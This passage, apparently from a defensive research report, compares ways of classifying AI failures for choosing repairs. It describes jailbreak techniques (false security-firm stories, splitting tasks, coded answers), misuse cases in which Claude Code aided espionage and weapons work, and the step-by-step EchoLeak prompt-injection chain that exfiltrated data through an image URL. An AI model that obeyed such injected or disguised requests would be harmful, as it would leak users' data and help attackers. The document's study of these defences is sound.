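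*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested two STRIDE variants on 110 master's students over two academic years. The students worked in randomly formed teams of about four. Each team had four supervised hours to diagram a home-monitoring system and list the threats to it, and the researchers marked each list against an answer key for that team's diagram. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, who worked in pairs during a two-hour class.

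In the table, precision is the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that a team found.

| Average per team | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Wrong threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
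| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 | Not measured | Not measured |

In the original experiment, the teams that checked parts did at least as well on every measure, but only the difference in recall was significant, with a p-value of 0.028. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the variants were equal. The recall result is easy to overlook because the replication left recall out. It is also fairly weak evidence, because testing three main measures gives three chances of a false alarm. A common correction for this would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and 0.028 is above that.

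The per-interaction teams, which checked crossings, may have missed more threats partly because their diagrams and lookup tables differed from the per-element teams'. Tuma and Scandariato note that the per-interaction teams tended to draw larger diagrams and had more complicated documentation to work from. The larger diagrams may have taken them more time, but they didn't add threats to find, since both groups had about 23 on average. Tampering makes up 15% of the entries in the per-element table but only 4% in the per-interaction table, and the per-interaction teams found significantly fewer tampering threats. However, 81% of the tampering threats they reported were correct, compared with 58% for the per-element teams. At least part of the difference in missed threats may therefore come from what Microsoft put in the tables and not from the choice between parts and crossings.

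In both groups, teams were more likely to be right about threats to data that crossed a trust boundary than about threats elsewhere. Tuma and Scandariato take this to confirm that boundaries help analysts focus. They may be right, but the best-known attacks, such as SQL injection, also tend to involve data crossing a boundary, and students would probably have recognised those anyway. The teams were also unsure where to draw the boundaries, and the method gave them no precise rule.

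A study in industry suggests that the order of an analysis can affect which threats people find, even when it doesn't affect how many. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed two teams of automotive experts, seven people in all, analysing software that updates a vehicle's control units from a phone. One team used ordinary STRIDE and ranked the threats at the end. The other first decided which assets mattered most and then looked only for threats to those. The teams were equally productive, but the team that started from the assets found twice as many high-priority threats, a difference that a count of all threats would not have shown. Tuma and colleagues report the same pattern in an extended version of the study, which covers 15 practitioners at two companies. With so few teams, one good expert could account for much of the difference.

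### Why "no significant difference" is not "equivalent"

The precision figures don't rule out a difference between checking parts and checking crossings. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. In a small experiment with widely scattered results, the data will rarely be surprising, even if a large difference exists.

To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore, and then test whether the true difference falls inside it. Mbaka and Tuma chose margins of half a correct threat per hour for productivity and five percentage points for precision. Their equivalence tests gave p-values of 0.72 and 0.40, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and they concluded that the variants were "not equivalent". That conclusion is too strong, because a failed test of equivalence leaves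 the question open, just as a failed test of difference does.

The published results for each team leave open whether checking crossings helps. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from them run from about 1.4 fewer correct threats per hour to 3.4 more, and from about 23 percentage points worse precision to 27 better. One per-interaction team finished in under an hour with 10 correct threats and 30 wrong ones, and without that team the group's average productivity drops from 3.57 to 2.77. Even if the variants really were identical, the researchers would have needed nearly 400 teams per variant for a good chance of showing that productivity was equivalent within the margin they chose.

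Experiments can sometimes show that two methods are equivalent. Mbaka and Tuma describe two experiments in which Labunets and colleagues compared a diagram-based method of assessing risk with a text-based one. In the first, people found threats more effectively with the diagrams. In the second, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and controls that people identified. A similar result for failure labels would be useful too, because a company could then choose the cheapest scheme.

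Comparisons between experiments need even more care than comparisons within one. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 57 students used an earlier version of STRIDE per element with a precision of 0.81. Precision for the same variant was 0.60 in the 2018 experiment and 0.40 in the replication. The classes differed in training, team size, time and marking, and those differences evidently affected precision far more than the choice of variant did within either experiment. Mbaka and Tuma also cite the 2018 experiment's precision as 0.62 and 0.58, although the 2018 paper gives 0.60 for both groups.

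### Do the diagrams themselves help?

Classifying a failure by boundary requires a picture of the system, so it matters whether such pictures improve people's judgement. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) asked 24 master's students six questions about the security of a Java application made up of many small services, then repeated the exercise a week later with a similar application. Half the students had a data flow diagram in the first week and the other half had one in the second, so each student's answers with a diagram could be compared with their answers without one.

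Students scored an average of 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement (p = 0.0025). The largest gain was on a question about which other services one service connects to, where the average score doubled. Students took roughly 35 minutes in both conditions. With the diagram, they scored slightly lower on pointing to the code that proved their answers.

This result is strong evidence for having a diagram, but the diagrams also included security annotations, such as which connections were encrypted, and links to the relevant code. One student wrote that the diagram alone answered almost every question. The students with diagrams therefore had more facts in an easily usable form, whereas a fair test of labels has to give both groups the same facts. Schneider and colleagues also report that students who used the code links for most questions scored 315% higher on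 evidence than those who didn't. But the students chose whether to use the links, and more careful students may have been more likely to use them.

A later experiment found less benefit. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and fabricated threats and asked which were real. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, the data flow diagram had no significant effect on their accuracy. The students still rated the data flow diagram as more useful than the sequence diagram. The two experiments are compatible if a diagram's benefit depends on what other information the reader has. Someone investigating an AI failure with full logs of what the agent read and did may also gain little from a boundary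 diagram.

There is still little evidence from practitioners or about whether language models help. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) is a plan for an experiment with professionals, following a pilot with 41 students. Participants would judge threats with a data flow diagram, with advice from a language model, with both or with neither. Half the threats are real and half are bogus, such as an attack on a code repository that the site's own protection rules would block. The language model in the plan is ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and the results with professionals do not appear to have been published.

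### Giving a model a list of jailbreak techniques

The most direct evidence for any of the three schemes is for classifying by technique, and it comes from an experiment in which a language model used the scheme. In October 2025, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues published *Guarding the Guardrails*, which sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families, such as impersonation and obfuscation. They had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian language model, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by technique. The attack succeeded in 185 of them.

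They then tested whether the classification helped GPT-5 recognise attacks. They used 91 successful jailbreaks, leaving out attempts to extract the model's hidden instructions or get round arbitrary restrictions, because malicious intent is hard to judge in those. GPT-5 read the user's side of each conversation, once with the classification in its instructions and once without, and had to either name the jailbreak technique or answer "benign".

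| | Detected with the classification | Missed with the classification |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected without it** | 58 | 2 |
| **Missed without it** | 13 | 18 |

Detection rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. An exact test on the 15 conversations where the two runs differed gives a p-value of about 0.007, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The serious weakness is that every conversation in the test was an attack, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A long list of ways users trick models may have taught GPT-5 to recognise those tricks, or may only have made it more suspicious, and we can't tell which without testing it on harmless conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that missed attacks are worse than false alarms. That is reasonable for some systems, but probably not for a company whose detector blocks a tenth of its customers' ordinary requests.

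In a second test, GPT-5 had to identify the techniques themselves. Average recall rose only from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families, and from 0.14 to 0.20 at the next level of detail. The gain would probably have been larger if the classification had mainly helped GPT-5 understand how the attacks worked. The researchers had also refined their categories using the same conversations, which favours the classification in both tests.

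Giarrusso and colleagues also argue that content labels give little help in catching the early steps of a jailbreak spread over several messages, because the harmful material may appear only at the end. This is plausible, but they didn't give GPT-5 a list of harms or a list of boundaries for comparison. A list of harms of the same length might have raised detection just as much. Even with perfect detection, someone would still have to choose the repair.

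### A trial of the question itself

No trial has yet compared the repairs people choose for AI failures under different classification schemes. A research group could run one at moderate cost by giving every participant the same facts about a failure, varying only the label, and measuring whether the chosen repair worked.

**Participants.** About 120 engineers who build AI agents or handle security reports would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. Students would be easier to recruit, but the reversal that Pedraza-García and colleagues describe makes them a risky substitute. Professionals will take part in demanding experiments. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of how language models change penetration testing, 40 people each had eight hours to look for weaknesses in a system. The researchers paired participants by experience and randomly assigned the two members of each pair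 to different conditions. The trial could match engineers in threes in the same way. It should also allow for some unusable responses. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) discarded 26 responses because the participants had failed most of the attention checks.

**Incidents.** The researchers would build 24 failures in working test systems: six each of jailbreaks, prompt injections, reward hacks and escapes. They would model these on real cases but change enough details that nobody could recall the published fix. Each participant would read about 12 of the 24 failures, each described in a two-page record with a diagram of the system. At ten minutes each, this would take two hours.

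For each scheme, two coders who haven't seen the possible repairs would write a one-line label for every incident. The labels should be about equally long and contain no advice. If the two coders disagree, half the participants would see one label and half the other, so that a scheme's unreliability counts against it in the results. This could matter a great deal for the boundary scheme, because Truong-Le and colleagues' coders often disagreed about where a safeguard sits.

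Each participant would work through three blocks of four incidents, one block per type of label, with the order of blocks and incidents randomised. Randomising avoids a problem in the patch experiment, which presented its four vulnerabilities in the same order to everyone and so couldn't separate the effect of learning from the difficulty of each vulnerability. People who have seen boundary labels may still keep looking for boundaries when the labels change, which would shrink any measured difference. The first block avoids this problem, so the researchers should also analyse it separately, though it contains only a third of the data.

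After reading each record, the participant would write down a repair and then choose a control from a menu of eight. The menu would include the control that each scheme naturally suggests and a few plausible but useless ones. Before the trial, the researchers would install each control in the test system and replay the original failure, ten close variants and 50 ordinary tasks. A control would count as right if it stopped the original failure and at least eight of the variants while blocking no more than two of the ordinary tasks. The main measure would be how often participants chose a right control, with time taken as a secondary measure.

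Testing the controls in advance removes most of the expert judgement from the scoring. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses a similar idea, checking threat modelling against applications with known, deliberate flaws rather than against a panel of people. Choosing from a menu is easier than real work, where an engineer has to think of the repair. The written answers partly make up for this, and experts who don't know which label a participant saw could score them.

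Around 90 usable participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference if engineers choose the right control 50% of the time with technique labels and 65% of the time with boundary labels. This estimate assumes that the benefit varies between incidents with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and it allows for two comparisons, boundary against technique and boundary against content. Recruiting 120 participants leaves room for exclusions.

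A smaller effect would be much harder to detect. To detect a gain of 10 points, the trial would need more than 1,000 participants if it used 24 incidents, but only about 230 if it used 48. Past a certain point, adding participants helps little, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether the chosen incidents are typical. These figures depend on a guess about the variation between incidents, which a pilot should measure first.

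About 40 more engineers should get no labels and instead answer a short checklist for each incident: what passed between the parts of the system, what the receiver checked, and what it then relied on. If boundary labels beat technique labels but do no better than the checklist, a company could keep the technique labels it already uses and add the checklist's three questions to its incident form.

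Language models could take the same test for very little money, and a model could see each incident under every label, in separate runs so that nothing carries over from one label to the next. This would be a good pilot, and the results would also be useful to companies that let models propose repairs. But repeated runs of one model can't be counted as independent participants, and the labels that help a model may not help engineers.

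## Jailbreaks sorted by content, technique and boundary

AI companies already sort jailbreaks by content and by technique, and they use both when they build safeguards. A scheme based on trust boundaries has to improve on that, which is hard because nearly all jailbreaks seem to break the same boundary, the one where a user's request reaches the model.

### Hazard lists

A company's usage policy bans broad kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks. A hazard list divides each ban into specific activities so that engineers know what to block. In mid-2026, after restoring public access to its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published such a list for cybersecurity. It sorts activities into four tiers, based largely on how useful each activity is to attackers compared with defenders.

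| Tier | Examples | What the safeguards should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
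| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Safety classifiers enforce the list. They are separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and can stop it. To build one, Anthropic writes a constitution, a set of rules describing allowed and forbidden material, and trains the classifier on examples that follow those rules.

The main argument for sorting by content is that an attacker can use any technique but still needs the forbidden material at the end, so a check for the material doesn't have to anticipate the technique. Content labels also let a company concentrate its protections where a mistake would be worst. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions because GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. At the other extreme, Anthropic makes no effort to stop users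 from extracting Claude's standing instructions, which it publishes anyway.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks follows the same logic. A jailbreak gets the lowest rating unless it lets attackers do more than their existing tools allow. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today, because scanners now detect the flaw. The scale also scores how easily an attacker could learn and reuse the technique, so the rating doesn't depend on content alone.

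A company that writes the list also has a lot of influence over which bypasses count as jailbreaks. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 about explosives and other sensitive topics. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help.

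Content labels work least well in the high-risk tier. Security professionals and criminals ask for the same things, and Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier given only the request can't determine either.

### Why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken* (2023), an early and influential paper on jailbreaks, attributes them to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and to avoid harm, and an attacker can word a request so that helpfulness outweighs avoiding harm. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more text in its initial training than in its safety training, so it may understand a harmful request in a form that the safety training never covered.

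*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps both causes and adds a third, lack of robustness, where safety training covered that kind of request but with so few examples that a slightly changed version gets through. A fourth category holds attacks that combine causes. Giarrusso and colleagues, whose list of techniques GPT-5 used in the detection experiment, sort attacks by what the attacker writes, so the two taxonomies divide the same attacks differently. In the table, "probably" marks a placement inferred from the definitions.

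| Attack | Family in Giarrusso and colleagues | Weakness in Peláez-González and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request posed as education or research | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Competing objectives |
| A harmful request that cites a trusted expert | Persuasion | Probably competing objectives |
| A harmful request in an unusual encoding | Encoding and obfuscation | Probably mismatched generalisation |
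| A harmful request with slight misspellings | Encoding and obfuscation | Probably lack of robustness |

These differences affect which fix an engineer chooses. For the first attack, an engineer given the family label might build a detector for false research stories, while one given the weakness label would more likely adjust how training balances helpfulness against harm. "Technique" therefore covers at least two schemes, and the one based on weaknesses in training is better for choosing a lasting fix.

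*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for technique labels. Anthropic's earlier classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons checked the user's input and the model's output separately. Some testers got past them by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and others by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. After identifying these two classes of attack, the researchers built a single classifier that judges each answer together with its question.

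Testers then found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are so small that a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in four even if the two systems were equally strong.

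The repair is still good, and it didn't add a filter for each trick. In the terms used here, the old output check was insufficient because it established only that an answer looked harmless by itself, not that it was harmless as a reply to that question. This description is accurate, but the engineers found the repair without it.

Better training can also make a model much more resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI used new training techniques to make Astra more robust, and the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. People who think only about checks outside the model could easily neglect such training.

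### Three misuse cases

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

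At the user–agent boundary, nothing established that the operators had permission to test these targets or that their tasks were legitimate when taken together. The model's training was the main safeguard, but it was insufficient because a plausible story doesn't show permission. The agent–tool boundary held in the ordinary sense, since the attackers had set up the tools themselves and given them the access they wanted. The victims' own systems also failed, for example by accepting stolen credentials, but Anthropic couldn't repair those.

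Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its cyber classifiers and began work on early detection of autonomous attacks. These measures did not stop close variants. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, but that model was available for only about two of the nine months covered.

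The September report also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code and another reviewing it. It hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The boundary record is almost the same as the spying campaign's, listing the user–agent boundary and an insufficient check on what the work was for. Anthropic banned the accounts and has since launched classifiers for explosives and weapons development.

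The third case began in May 2026, when a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. Its investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where the company offers no service. The platform routed their traffic through the United States to get past the regional block.

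The content check worked here, but the location check, which is ordinary software, failed because a connection from an American server doesn't show where the user is. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days and soon using accounts under fresh identities. The operator then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. This was a second failure at the user–agent boundary, this time with the model responsible for enforcing it.

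| Case | Content label suggests | Technique label suggests | Boundary record suggests | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign | Classifiers for hacking | Training against false identities, detection of split tasks | Proof that the user may test the target | Bans, better cyber classifiers, work on early detection |
| Rocket software | Classifiers for weapons development | Detection of work split across sessions | Checks on the user and on linked sessions | Bans, new weapons classifiers |
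| Virus research | Classifiers for dangerous biology | Detection of relays and disguised purposes | Proof of who and where the end user is | Bans, removal of relay networks |

The content label comes closest to the applied repair in the first two cases. This is only weak evidence in its favour, since Anthropic's investigators organise their work by harm area and would naturally choose repairs of that kind. In the rocket case, though, the content label is more useful because engineers can tell from it which classifier to build, whereas "user–agent, insufficient" could describe many other conversations.

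### When every jailbreak gets the same label

A boundary label seems to be of little use if all jailbreaks share it. Almost every chatbot jailbreak would be classified as a failure of the user–agent boundary, enforced by the model's training, with an insufficient check. A coded message and a false story about a security firm would therefore get identical labels, although they need different repairs. Zheng and colleagues' rule for reward hacking was to group two failures only if they need the same evidence and the same repair, and the user–agent category breaks that rule.

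The full record is more informative than the label because it includes the missing assurance, which was permission to test the targets in the spying campaign and the user's location in the virus case. These suggest different controls. But the analyst records this information in the sentence written in step 2 of the coding procedure, and could write the same sentence without a list of boundaries.

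A defender of the scheme can reply that even a shared label is useful if it leads engineers to better fixes. If the model's training keeps failing at the same boundary, they should stop patching one technique after another and add checks that don't depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives some support for this. In tests, Mythos 5.1, the version of Anthropic's model with fewer safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the less capable Claude Opus 5. The spies had exploited this same weakness.

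But moving a check outside the model doesn't necessarily end the patching of individual techniques. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company responded by training a classifier, separate from the model, to target the reported behaviour. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

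The patch may not have improved safety much either. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, because the US government had imposed export controls on the model over it. Still, classifying the bypass by what it gave an attacker would have been more useful here than classifying it by the boundary it crossed.

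Content labels also lead to outside checks. Anthropic built its classifiers from hazard lists, and OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections because of a threshold for cyber capability. So the defender's reply works much better against a scheme that sorts by the attacker's wording than against a hazard list.

Classifiers also fit poorly into step 4, which separates enforcement by ordinary software from enforcement by the model's own training. A classifier runs outside the model, so an attack that works on the model may not work on the classifier. But it learned its task from examples, and nobody can predict its errors by reading a rule. It is best recorded as a learned check outside the model.

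### What the outside checks achieve and cost

Published figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Cunningham and colleagues) | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of all queries refused |
| Classifier for the June 2026 bypass (Anthropic) | Over 99% of cases of that technique blocked | More false alarms in routine coding, with no figure given |
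| Biology classifiers on Anthropic's most capable models | Before Fable 5's release, they confined at least one researcher to much weaker models | On Fable 5, almost all biology queries blocked at launch, with about 85% fewer fallbacks after a later update |

The weapons classifiers have the best published results. In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal attack, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal attacks on an intermediate version, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. The system needs only 3.5% of the computing power that the previous classifiers used.

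The refusal rate comes from a month of running the classifiers in the background on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with 0.38% for an earlier system, a figure from a previous study. In their own comparison, the older classifiers refused 0.073% and two intermediate designs refused less than 0.04%, so the improvement in false refusals is smaller than it first appears.

An average over all traffic also hides which users are refused most. If biologists sent 0.5% of all queries and received all of the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifiers refused one in ten of their queries. Fable 5's launch was a much more extreme case. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries so that it could release the model for other uses sooner. In August it retrained the classifier on more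 detailed rules, with advice from outside experts. Ordinary health and classroom questions now mostly get through, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback (a switch to a less capable model). A fallback disrupts the user less than a refusal, because some model still answers. It also limits what an attacker can get. Fable 5.1's classifiers fire so consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests that the model performs almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8. Interruptions can be more disruptive for agents, which may be hours into a job. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that a false alarm could slow, pause or stop a long task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity.

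Classifiers have a limit that better training data can't remove. The September misuse report includes two toxin projects whose methods could yield either medicines or poisons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through, as designed. The company concluded that a classifier can't both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. A boundary record suggests the same repair, though Anthropic reached it while sorting cases by harm.

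Identity checks are harder to build than classifiers, and comparable error rates don't seem to be public. The June export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks.

Even good vetting at sign-up can't show who is using an account later. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let software call a model. The keys were valid and belonged to legitimate customers, so this was what Kim and colleagues call an identity gap. Their usual control is to tie a credential to a device or session, which a better classifier or stricter vetting would not do.

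## Prompt injection and defences placed at the boundary

A prompt injection comes from a third party, not the user, so a system can in principle treat the attacker's text differently from the user's request. A boundary label should therefore help more with prompt injection than with jailbreaks. Researchers have tested enough defences to check whether it does.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. Aim published the details on 11 June.

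Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack worked.

1. The attacker sent an email with instructions that seemed to address the human recipient. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, and the model read them together.
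3. Following the email, the model put sensitive internal data into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot had a filter that removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. The page allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The service passed the data to the attacker's server.

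EchoLeak required the employee to ask Copilot a question but not to click anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records it as a demonstration, not realised harm, because Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Microsoft still rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

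The boundary record has three crossings and two missing assurances.

| Crossing | Check | What the check didn't establish | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email to model (content–agent) | Classifier for injected instructions | The instructions came from the employee | Origin of the first gap, insufficient |
| Model's answer to chat page (agent–tool) | Link filter | Displaying the answer would send nothing to an outsider | Origin of the second gap, faulty |
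| Browser to network (runtime–host) | List of approved sites | The approved site wouldn't pass the data on | Second gap, propagated |

The chat page acts on the model's output without anyone's approval, so it can be treated as a tool, though this stretches the term. Kumar and colleagues likewise count automatic fetching as an action by the agent. The link filter was faulty because it missed a format that its designers presumably meant it to catch. Fixing it might not have stopped the attack, because the final version used an address on a Microsoft site, which a working filter could have accepted.

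The three schemes suggest different repairs.

| Scheme | Label | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Leak of confidential business data | Scan answers for sensitive data |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection | Train the classifier on disguised emails and catch more link formats |
| Boundary | Content–agent, insufficient; agent–tool, faulty | Keep outside email out of answers that use internal files, and stop the chat page from contacting outside servers |

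The content repair is weak because the employee was entitled to see the data, and a useful answer often contains sensitive material. The technique repair is better but has no clear end point. Ravia points out that the email's instructions could easily pass for instructions to a person, which makes them inherently hard to detect.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft officially described the flaw as "AI command injection", which is a technique label. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which is based on public sources, says Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of some Copilot answers. Microsoft also began stripping the missed link format and embedded images from incoming outside content. The first change matches the boundary repair, and the second is closer to the technique repair. Microsoft seems to have made a boundary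 repair while using a technique name, as OpenAI did with its confirmation step.

ShadowLeak, a similar attack on another product, also from 2025, suggests why the origin of an attack matters. A hidden instruction in an email got ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find private data in a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's site. OpenAI's servers sent the request, so a stricter list of approved sites in the user's browser would not have stopped it. The attack entered at the same boundary as the earlier one, although the data left by a different route.

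Reddy and Gujral's table of mitigations seems to support repairs at the exit. They mark a stricter list of approved sites as stopping the final leak, and separating outside text from trusted text as not stopping it. But they ran no experiments, and elsewhere they write that EchoLeak would have failed by design if Copilot had never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects.

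Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, attributes EchoLeak to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the theft. This rule is easier to apply than a boundary record because an engineer can check it against a list of the agent's permissions. It also covers a combination of crossings, which a single boundary label would not show.

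Ravia argues that better names lead to better defences. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Ravia thinks that naming one kind, the stack overflow, was extremely important to the development of stack canaries, which are marker values that reveal tampering. Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for attacks like EchoLeak, in which untrusted text gets a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The definition describes a boundary failure, though Ravia doesn't call it one. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the name came before the defence or caused it. Aim also sells protection against scope violations.

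A 2026 attack that harmed a real victim would be a better test than a demonstration, but no prompt injection from that year appears to have both a confirmed victim and a published repair. Most published flaws resemble EchoLeak in this respect. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 285 records from responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five involved realised harm.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

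Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It is the best-known attempt to build the missing boundary outside the model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design and explains its parts. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send the site manager the delivery address from a supplier's latest email.

1. **Planning.** A "privileged" model reads the employee's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, look up the site manager and send the message. This model never reads the email.
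2. **Running the plan.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program and makes the tool calls.
3. **Reading untrusted text.** When the program needs the address, the interpreter passes the email to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. **Tagging.** The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant permission.
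5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or blocks the call.

If the supplier's email also contains an instruction for assistants to attach the hospital tender, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't add a step to the plan. At worst, it can return a false address. If the plan also took the recipient from the email, the policy could block the message because a stranger had chosen where it would go.

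Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy, needs a policy for every tool and doesn't inspect the agent's final output to the user. They work for a security vendor and propose additions of their own, but these limits follow from CaMeL's design. Because of the last limit, CaMeL alone might not have stopped EchoLeak. A quarantined model that read the attacker's email together with internal files could have returned an answer containing the harmful image address. To prevent this, the designers would have had to treat displaying an image as an outward action with its own policy.

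The tags can also fail. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes the variable. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The paper also reports that CaMeL reruns failed programs in a loop that its tags don't cover, which could leak a secret one bit at a time. An attacker would probably find these leaks hard to use, since the privileged model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text, but they show that a boundary built from ordinary software can have a faulty check.

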